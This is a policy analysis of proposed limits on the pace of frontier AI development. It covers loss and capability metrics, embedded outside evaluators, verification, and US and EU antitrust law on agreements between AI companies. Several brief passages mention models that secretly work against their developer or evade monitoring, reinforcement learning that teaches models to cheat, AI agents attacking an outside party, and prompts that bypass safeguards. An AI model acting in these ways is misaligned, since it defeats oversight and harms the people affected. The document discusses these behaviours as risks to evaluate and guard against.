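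When Jakub Pachocki proposed the measure in November, he published the figures for 13 of OpenAI's models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. OpenAI had measured perplexity on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. The set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artifact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

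Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own curve and an argument against relying on loss alone. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* give the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
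|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, because OpenAI improved them mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A limit forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining could push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

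He would instead combine a capability score for the finished model with direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. The research speedup is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement and probably the hardest to measure. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast. Anthropic had separately reported that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work. An agreement limiting "acceleration" would first have to specify which of these measures it covered.

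Some of the disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan may reflect their companies' interests, since each company would presumably prefer a measure that constrains its methods less. But Kaplan's table uses OpenAI's own losses, and given those figures, loss alone seems unworkable as a speed limit. Loss is still useful as one of several measures, because evaluators could tell from a sudden drop that a much stronger model was coming before reinforcement learning had begun.

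### How embedded evaluators work

Most of these measures concern models that outsiders can't reach, so someone inside the company has to take or check them. Amodei's plan gives that job to embedded evaluators. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, is the most developed arrangement of this kind. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

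Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is now in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only those in the top tier, which includes METR, get access like an employee's.

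OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

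The details support him. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

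For checking a limit on pace, the scope of the evaluators' work may matter more than their access to Slack. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, not on how fast its capabilities are growing. An evaluator who studies one training run in depth can learn a lot about it but might never hear of another. To verify a limit, evaluators would need a list of all training runs and a way to test that it was complete. Compute is a poor measure of capability, but compute records could still help because a large block of unexplained chip time would be worth asking about.

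### Checking without giving away secrets

Evidence that would convince a rival is often useful to that rival. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviews for its report on Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drove the speedup would have given others "a roadmap" for going faster.

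McCandlish's argument is self-serving but may well be correct, because the race would probably speed up if every company learned how Anthropic had doubled its pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz especially regretted the loss of METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. Anyone planning a limit would most want to know about those bottlenecks.

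The evaluator can partly solve this problem by seeing everything and telling rivals very little. METR could inspect a training run and report only that it stayed within an agreed limit. B would learn whether A had cheated, but not how A trains its models or how far ahead it is. B would then have less reason to cut corners out of fear that the race is close. This works only if B trusts METR, but an organisation whose reputation depends on accurate reports is easier to trust than a competitor.

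The evaluator's independence is then crucial, and the companies have been reluctant to grant it. As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies also choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings, but a rival relying on such a report would want to know whether a less cautious author would have written something different.

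Another precaution under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but no individual could then directly compare how two companies were applying the same limit. METR might get around this problem by having separate teams run identical tests and exchange only the results.

Some checks require a company to reveal very little confidential information. In late November, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see training begin. It still accepted that something in the schedule had moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An evaluator who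 had recorded the planned date beforehand could have confirmed the delay without publishing anything about the model.

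## What antitrust law allows competitors to agree on

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove the agreement's existence and terms in court. For example, evaluators who could prove that every company was keeping to a limit would also be collecting evidence that the companies had agreed on one.

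Whether such an agreement would be illegal in the United States depends mainly on Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would outlaw most business contracts, because most restrict trade in some way. A farmer who promises her whole crop to one mill, for example, can't sell it to another. So the Supreme Court has long read Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that separate companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained competition.

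A company that acts alone can't violate Section 1. OpenAI could stop all training for a year without breaking it.

### When public statements amount to an agreement

Companies can make an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema business sent the same letter to eight film distributors and listed all eight as recipients. He asked them to stop letting other cinemas show their films cheaply on later runs or as half of a double feature. The distributors largely complied. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the request with one another, but the Supreme Court still inferred an agreement. Each distributor knew that its rivals had received the same invitation, and each risked losing business if it accepted alone. Amodei's essay was also an invitation that every recipient knew its rivals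 had received.

Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove that competitors made an agreement. If one petrol station raises its prices and the station across the road follows, they have not necessarily agreed on anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had told a newspaper that invading a neighbour's territory might make quick money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court threw out the case because the companies had obvious reasons of their own to stay in their own territories. Since then, a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, or the case ends before the plaintiffs can demand internal documents.

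Courts therefore look for further signs of an agreement, such as conduct that would make no sense for a company unless its rivals did the same. This is a problem for supporters of pacing, who argue that slowing down makes sense only if rivals slow down too. An executive who calls it suicidal to slow down alone, and then slows down, seems to be counting on rivals to do the same. But a company that pauses after its own agents have attacked an outsider has an independent reason to pause.

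The closest precedent may be a 2015 lawsuit by passengers against the four largest US airlines. The passengers alleged that executives had used investor calls and an industry conference to reassure one another about "capacity discipline", meaning limits on the number of seats they flew. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2016. Southwest later settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The executives' statements were public and concerned output, as the posts about pacing arguably did, but the passengers could also point to the airlines' actual decisions about how many seats to fly.

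### Two ways to judge an agreement

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements, including those to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output, without considering their effects or the reasons for them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline during the Depression to keep prices from collapsing. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition had been ruinous. It also held that the companies would have gained no immunity even if federal officials had known about the programme and "winked at" it. Informal encouragement from the White House would therefore not protect AI companies either.

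Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market.
2. If so, the companies must show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

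Plaintiffs in rule-of-reason cases usually fail at the first step, which is to show substantial harm to competition. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited a count of 897 such cases since 1977, of which courts decided 809 on that ground. Holland & Knight therefore call the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason "outcome-determinative" for pacing. That may be slightly too strong, since harm would be much easier to show than usual if nearly all the frontier developers joined an agreement.

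The rule of reason doesn't guarantee a favorable result either. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because college football teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules, and it still struck down their limit on televised games.

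### Joint projects and shared information

A restriction that would be illegal by itself can be lawful as part of a legitimate joint project. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint, and it must serve the project and be reasonably necessary for it. For example, someone who buys a bakery may reasonably insist that the seller not open another one across the street right away, since the buyer would otherwise be paying for customers who soon leave.

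Suppose two AI companies set up a joint laboratory to test whether their models can evade monitoring. They could probably agree not to use each other's test results for product development, and perhaps to keep a model off the market for the two weeks its tests take. The laboratory wouldn't make it lawful for them to also agree on a six-month break from all frontier training, because the tests don't require one.

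Exchanging information with competitors is not illegal per se, but it can help to prove an agreement or be unlawful in its own right. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another on request what they had last charged a particular customer. The Supreme Court found a violation even though they had not promised to match those prices, because the exchange kept prices from falling as they otherwise would have. Courts worry most about information that is secret, concerns the future and identifies a company, particularly if the market has few sellers. Frontier AI has very few sellers, so sharing the planned release date of the next model would be risky by these criteria, though a description of last month's attack on a model would be fairly harmless.

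### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department can bring civil cases, and it can prosecute blatant violations as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. The FTC can also act, even against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. States and private parties can sue too, so a promise of leniency from the federal government would not protect companies from every lawsuit. The companies may not get that promise anyway. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration has dismissed their request for an exemption.

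Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit receive three times their losses plus legal costs. If 10 million Americans each paid $20 a month for an AI subscription, and a court found that a year-long slowdown cost them 5 percent of what they paid, their loss would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies, which would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute. That sum is modest for a frontier developer, and the larger deterrents are probably the years of litigation, the disclosure of internal messages and the risk that a judge will forbid a practice the company relies on.

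### The engineers who said that competition was dangerous

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a safety argument very similar to the one for pacing. The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. If they couldn't agree on a fee, the client could turn to another engineer but could not compare offers.

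The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to underbid and then skimp on design and inspection, making buildings and bridges less safe. The Court did not need to decide whether this was true, because it ruled that judges applying the rule of reason may consider only how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for a particular industry. It called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if they are badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would effectively repeal the statute. An industry that thinks competition is unsuitable for it has to make that argument to Congress.

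The prisoner's dilemma argument for a pacing agreement looks weak under this decision, because the engineers said much the same about themselves.

The decision leaves room for some safety agreements. The Court accepted that professional rules may regulate and promote competition, so a rule against deceptively low bids might have survived. A common reliability test would similarly help customers choose between models. The engineers' ban applied to every project and client, however simple the project or expert the client. A narrower restriction, triggered by a measured danger, would be easier to defend as part of a joint testing project, though the Court's reasoning about dangerous products would still apply. Some lawyers also now argue that an AI disaster could destroy the market itself, which the engineers never claimed about a collapsed bridge.

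In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers in Washington had stopped accepting new cases from poor defendants until the city raised their fees, which were so low that the defence of the poor arguably suffered. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, so the lawyers' good motives didn't help them. But the Court also recognised that competitors may jointly lobby the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition among them. AI companies can therefore campaign together for a legal limit on how fast they develop AI, but the campaign would not be a defence if they agreed to impose a limit on themselves in the meantime.

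### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also bans "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. It applies to American companies when their conduct affects competition in the EU. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

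The article's examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would closely match that description, so the companies would have to rely on an exception with four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. A slowdown fits awkwardly with the condition about progress. A company could argue that a model nobody can control isn't progress, but the company would bear the burden of proof.

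European judges have another way to take public interests into account. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the ban was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. At the end of 2023, the court ruled that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, which might include an explicit cap on AI development.

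### Two car cases

Competition authorities have twice accused carmakers of cooperating on cleaner engines to avoid competing over them. In both cases, the companies had started with technical cooperation that seemed harmless.

In 1955, the American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties, which they said would produce cleaner cars sooner. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that the companies had used the arrangement to keep any of them from getting ahead. According to the government, they agreed in 1961 not to install a device that captured engine fumes on cars sold outside California until the 1963 models. In 1964, they allegedly planned to withhold exhaust controls from Californian cars until the 1967 models. They installed the controls on the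 1966 models only after the state had approved devices from independent manufacturers. The carmakers settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, and promised not to restrain competition over pollution controls.

Farmers whose crops the smog had damaged also sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1973 that their losses fell outside the part of the economy where the alleged conspiracy had restrained competition. Antitrust law compensates people harmed as participants in a market and offers much less to people harmed by pollution from the products sold there.

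The European case led to the fine of about $1 billion that critics of Amodei's plan cite. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean more of its exhaust before a refill. The Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 the companies had agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and had shared an understanding of how much fluid an average car would use. This assured each company that the others wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development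 alone as a cartel.

The Commission also told the companies that it had been acceptable to standardise the filler neck through which drivers add the fluid, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop dosing software. By analogy, AI companies could agree on how to run a test for dangerous capabilities, but it would be illegal for them to agree not to do better than the test requires.

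These cases weigh against agreements that hold back safety, whereas a pacing agreement would hold back the capability that creates the danger. That difference matters a great deal morally but may matter less legally, because in both situations rivals agree to delay technology that customers could otherwise buy.

### How risky each kind of coordination is

A rough ranking of the five kinds of coordination follows from these rules:

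| Kind of coordination | How a court would probably classify it | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats and incidents | Information exchange | Low | Talk about prices or future releases |
| Testing one another's models | Information exchange or a joint project | Low to moderate | Results that reach a rival's product team |
| Common safety standards | Standard setting | Moderate | Tests that favour the leaders, or a boycott of those who fail |
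| Conditions for release | A joint refusal to sell, perhaps ancillary to testing | High | A rule that one company's failure stops the others |
| Limits on pace | A restriction on output and innovation | Highest | A fixed cap with penalties for exceeding it |

Sharing a warning about an attack lets each company fix its own model and remain free to compete. The antitrust risk rises if the people sharing the warning also decide when to release the next model.

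Testing raises more antitrust difficulty because of what the testers learn. Under Musk's proposal to give rivals early access to new models, each company would learn what its competitors were about to sell. Using a separate testing team that can't talk to the company's product developers would reduce the risk, and using an independent evaluator would reduce it further. But the evaluator could still create legal risk by passing messages between companies. If METR told Anthropic that OpenAI would delay a model provided Anthropic did the same, and both then delayed, a court could infer an agreement between them even if they had never spoken.

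Common standards normally fall under the rule of reason because they can make products safer and easier to compare, but competitors have sometimes abused them. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas heater claimed that an industry association, whose members included its competitors, had refused to certify the heater after unfair tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. AI companies would face fairly little antitrust risk if they published objective tests and let everyone decide whether to use them. The risk would be much greater if they also persuaded cloud providers to cut off a developer that failed the tests.

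The legal risk of a condition for release depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers hear about it and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting defined safety thresholds. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement could be illegal per se. Felstead calls it "more defensible" for each company to contract separately with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

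Holland & Knight draws a similar distinction for pacing. A judge would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise, however, does not assure any company that its rivals will slow down too.

### Whether a limit on pace could survive in court

Opponents of a limit argue that the companies would be agreeing to compete less, since they compete largely by making their models more capable. Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for existing ones. Opponents also argue that the remedy for dangerous competition is legislation, as the Supreme Court said in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, and that a company that fears its own next model can hold it back without an agreement.

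Defenders of a pacing agreement for AI can reply that judges normally reserve the per se rule for practices they understand from experience, and no court has ruled on such an agreement. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), composers had jointly set a single price for a licence covering all of their music. This was literally price fixing, but the Supreme Court sent it to the rule of reason because the licence saved broadcasters from thousands of separate negotiations. The analogy is imperfect because the composers' licence was a new product, and an agreement that only limits pace would not create one.

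A more ambitious defence is that preventing a catastrophe preserves competition. David Lawrence, the former Justice Department official, takes this view, arguing that such agreements increase output. Suppose a pact would cut one year's output by 10 percent, but lower from 4 percent to 1 percent the chance of a disaster that closes the market for ten years. It would prevent an expected loss of 3 percent of ten years' output, or 0.3 years' worth. That is three times the reduction, so customers would on average get more AI with the pact than without it.

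This argument is attractive because it appeals to competition, which antitrust law protects. The companies can argue that there will be more competition in the long run if the market survives, which the engineers couldn't plausibly have said about bridges. They don't have to claim that safety is more important than competition.

The argument's weakness is that the companies would have to show the benefit, and the figures above are invented. To break even, the pact would have to reduce the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. The companies would struggle to prove a reduction of that size when their own experts' estimates of the danger differ by much more. If judges accepted unproved estimates, airlines or chemical companies could justify cartels the same way.

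The argument also covers only part of the potential harm. Most victims of a catastrophe would not lose anything *as customers*, and the Supreme Court has been unwilling to let benefits outside a market excuse harm within it. It took that position in a 1963 bank merger case, and *Alston* did not settle how far it extends to agreements. A court might therefore have to ignore the harm to bystanders, which is the main reason for calling the race a market failure.

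Courts have sometimes been more lenient. Eight Ivy League universities and MIT used to agree on how much financial aid to offer students whom more than one of them had admitted. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have considered MIT's argument that the agreement improved education and gave poorer students more choice. The Justice Department then settled. AI companies could similarly argue that reliability is part of product quality. Felstead also sees some merit in the view that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't part of any transaction. A judge who accepted this view might be more willing to allow monitored pauses triggered by a failed test.

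A fixed cap that companies wrote and enforced themselves would probably be illegal. A pause tied to a joint testing programme that lasted only as long as the tests required would have a reasonable chance of being legal. But a company's chief lawyer has to give advice before anyone knows how a judge will rule, and Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court deters companies even from collaboration that might turn out to be lawful.

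### The class action over the September posts

A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 may be the first test of what antitrust law allows AI companies to agree on, though the companies may never have made the alleged agreement. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. The four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, which makes subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

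The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Stan reports that they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer, and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis were the acceptance. Huamani (2026) adds in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the employees' statement in July.

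The plaintiffs also cite what the executives said about the law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman declined to wait for one, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that OpenAI was already working with two of its rivals. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. The request is weak evidence, because a company that asks permission to talk may not have talked yet. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it refers to actual contact between competitors, but it doesn't show whether the companies discussed pace.

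The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety by itself, and they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They don't claim that the companies' fears are fake, but they oppose an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers, so precedent supports the plaintiffs on this point.

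The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that the companies agreed on a restraint. None of the executives named a cap, a date or a model to delay. Altman's clearest promise was "we will do the same", in the post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). That promise was about evaluators, whom a company can admit without slowing down. The plaintiffs could cite *Interstate Circuit* to argue that the companies accepted a common plan and would work out the details later. Under *Twombly*, a judge would have to find that argument plausible, and an innocent explanation is that each company had its own worries about safety.

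Even if there was an agreement, subscribers must show that it harmed them. They would have to compare the models they got with the ones they would have had without it, and separate the effects of any joint slowdown from those of companies' own decisions, such as OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack. An injunction might be easier to get than damages, because a plaintiff can seek one against threatened harm.

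Another hurdle is arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Companies often require it in their terms of service, usually to prevent class actions. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reports that SpaceXAI invoked arbitration and asked to leave the case, and that the plaintiffs opposed the request on October 27. Plaintiffs who avoid arbitration can still have claims dismissed in court. In a separate case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge refused to send the users' claims to arbitration but threw out their antitrust claim.

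Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 16, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. This procedural ruling keeps the four companies together as defendants but does not decide whether they made an agreement or whether any agreement was illegal.

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued the same four companies and Meta for the opposite reason. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they asked a court in San Francisco to halt the development of the most advanced models under California's law on unfair business practices. If the nonprofits won, the companies would all slow down because a judge had ordered each of them to, and Section 1 would probably not prevent that.

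## Whether an exemption or official guidance would help

Antitrust law can keep companies from cooperating either by forbidding what they want to do or by leaving their lawyers too unsure to approve something a court would probably allow. Only Congress can lift an actual prohibition, but a clear statement from antitrust enforcers might reassure cautious lawyers.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, concedes that most safety work, such as joint testing and sharing incident reports, is probably already legal. But a judge might find a coordinated pause illegal under the per se rule.

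Participants in the debate often confuse three remedies. An exemption is a statute that takes certain conduct outside antitrust law, so it binds judges. A safe harbor sets conditions under which officials won't challenge conduct or a company faces less liability. Guidance explains how officials read the law. As Mondaq points out, an agency can't create an exemption by itself, and its guidance controls only its own decisions, although judges may find it persuasive. No promise from the Justice Department would have prevented the subscribers' class action over the September posts.

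### The tools that already exist

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984. Its supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The act guarantees that courts will judge a joint research project under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to actual losses. If a joint testing project illegally cost customers $120 million, its members would owe that amount instead of $360 million.

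The act's definition of a joint project includes experiments, tests and exchanges of research information, so it could cover two companies testing each other's models. But it protects only people who make or carry out a contract. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the sponsors of an exemption bill, argues that AI research often moves too fast for companies to agree on a contract first. A researcher who finds a flaw that also affects a rival's model needs to be able to call someone at the rival without waiting for one.

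The act also excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a member's products. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review. This would only guarantee that courts judge such a pause under the rule of reason. The companies would still have to defend it by its effects on competition, as the engineers' case requires.

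In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC addressed a similar worry about cyberattacks. Lawyers had been warning companies that telling competitors about an attack might be illegal. The agencies said that sharing technical details, such as the signature of a piece of malware, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement is still in force, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, argues that it doesn't clearly cover newer threats, such as prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The statement also doesn't settle whether competitors may discuss release dates or the pace of development.

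The 2014 statement did not fully reassure companies. In December 2015, Congress followed it with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law. According to Just Security, the act may have changed little about what was legal but made the law much clearer. Exemptions can also expire. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in February 2026 Congress renewed this one only until the end of September.

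A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it doesn't currently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to take a position. In 2020, for example, it told Avanci that the company's platform for licensing 5G patents was unlikely to harm competition. An answer often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning but might be acceptable for a permanent testing programme.

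On July 8, 2026, the department relaunched these letters with an "open invitation" to companies. On August 5, it withdrew one issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, discuss the two events together as evidence of how much such guidance is worth. The 1987 letter lasted 39 years, which shows that such guidance can last a long time. But a letter states only what the department intends at the time, so an AI company that had built a joint programme around one could lose its protection if officials changed their minds.

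Felstead suspects that AI companies have avoided asking because the department might decline to answer after they had told enforcers about their plans.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to help the national defence. Companies that carry out these agreements gain a defence against antitrust claims. This would suit Amodei's wish for the government to mediate between rivals, but the president has to want the agreement, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

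### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included two "safety zones", in which the agencies presumed that a collaboration was legal. One covered companies that together held at most 20 percent of any affected market. The other covered joint research if at least three independent competitors could do similar work.

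The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and put nothing in their place. They said the guidelines relied on outdated methods and didn't address technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented. In February 2026, under new leadership, the agencies opened a public inquiry into what new guidelines should contain. In the Justice Department's announcement, Ferguson said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

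New guidelines have been slow to appear. The agencies were still revising the old ones in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on September 17 that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. In October, Mondaq still described new guidance as a possibility.

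Frontier developers probably lost less than other companies when the guidelines were withdrawn. The safety zones never covered agreements that are illegal per se, and the general zone was limited to collaborations with no more than 20 percent of the market, which the leading AI companies together would almost certainly exceed. The research zone required at least three independent competitors outside the collaboration. OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified by counting Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, but if Google had joined them, they would have needed another competitor, perhaps one in China. The zones were therefore a poor fit for safety agreements, which work best when every capable developer joins.

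### What the proposals would cover

Several groups used the 2026 inquiry to ask for safe harbors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute made the broadest request on AI, asking for protection for work on safety as well as security, including work on hallucinations and on models whose behaviour drifts over time. But it endorses the limits proposed by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would exclude agreements that simply restrict output.

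The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) would restore the 20 percent market-share threshold and set a higher one of 25 percent for joint research, as the EU does. Under its proposal, companies could share technical information about cyberattacks whatever their market share. They could also pool data if an independent body ran the pool, removed or combined identifying details, excluded current business plans and admitted others on equal terms. ICLE supports open safety standards in a passage about workers' qualifications and workplace safety, so its support might not extend to tests of AI models.

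The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, proposes restoring an older safe harbor for exchanging information, originally from health care, in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*. The comments don't discuss AI safety as such. The safe harbor required an outside party to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic needed at least five contributors, none of whom could account for more than a quarter of it. These conditions suit a survey of hospital costs, but they would delay a warning about an attack on an AI model by at least three months and prevent it from revealing whose model was attacked. ITIF regards the conditions as a minimum and wants looser rules for harmless data.

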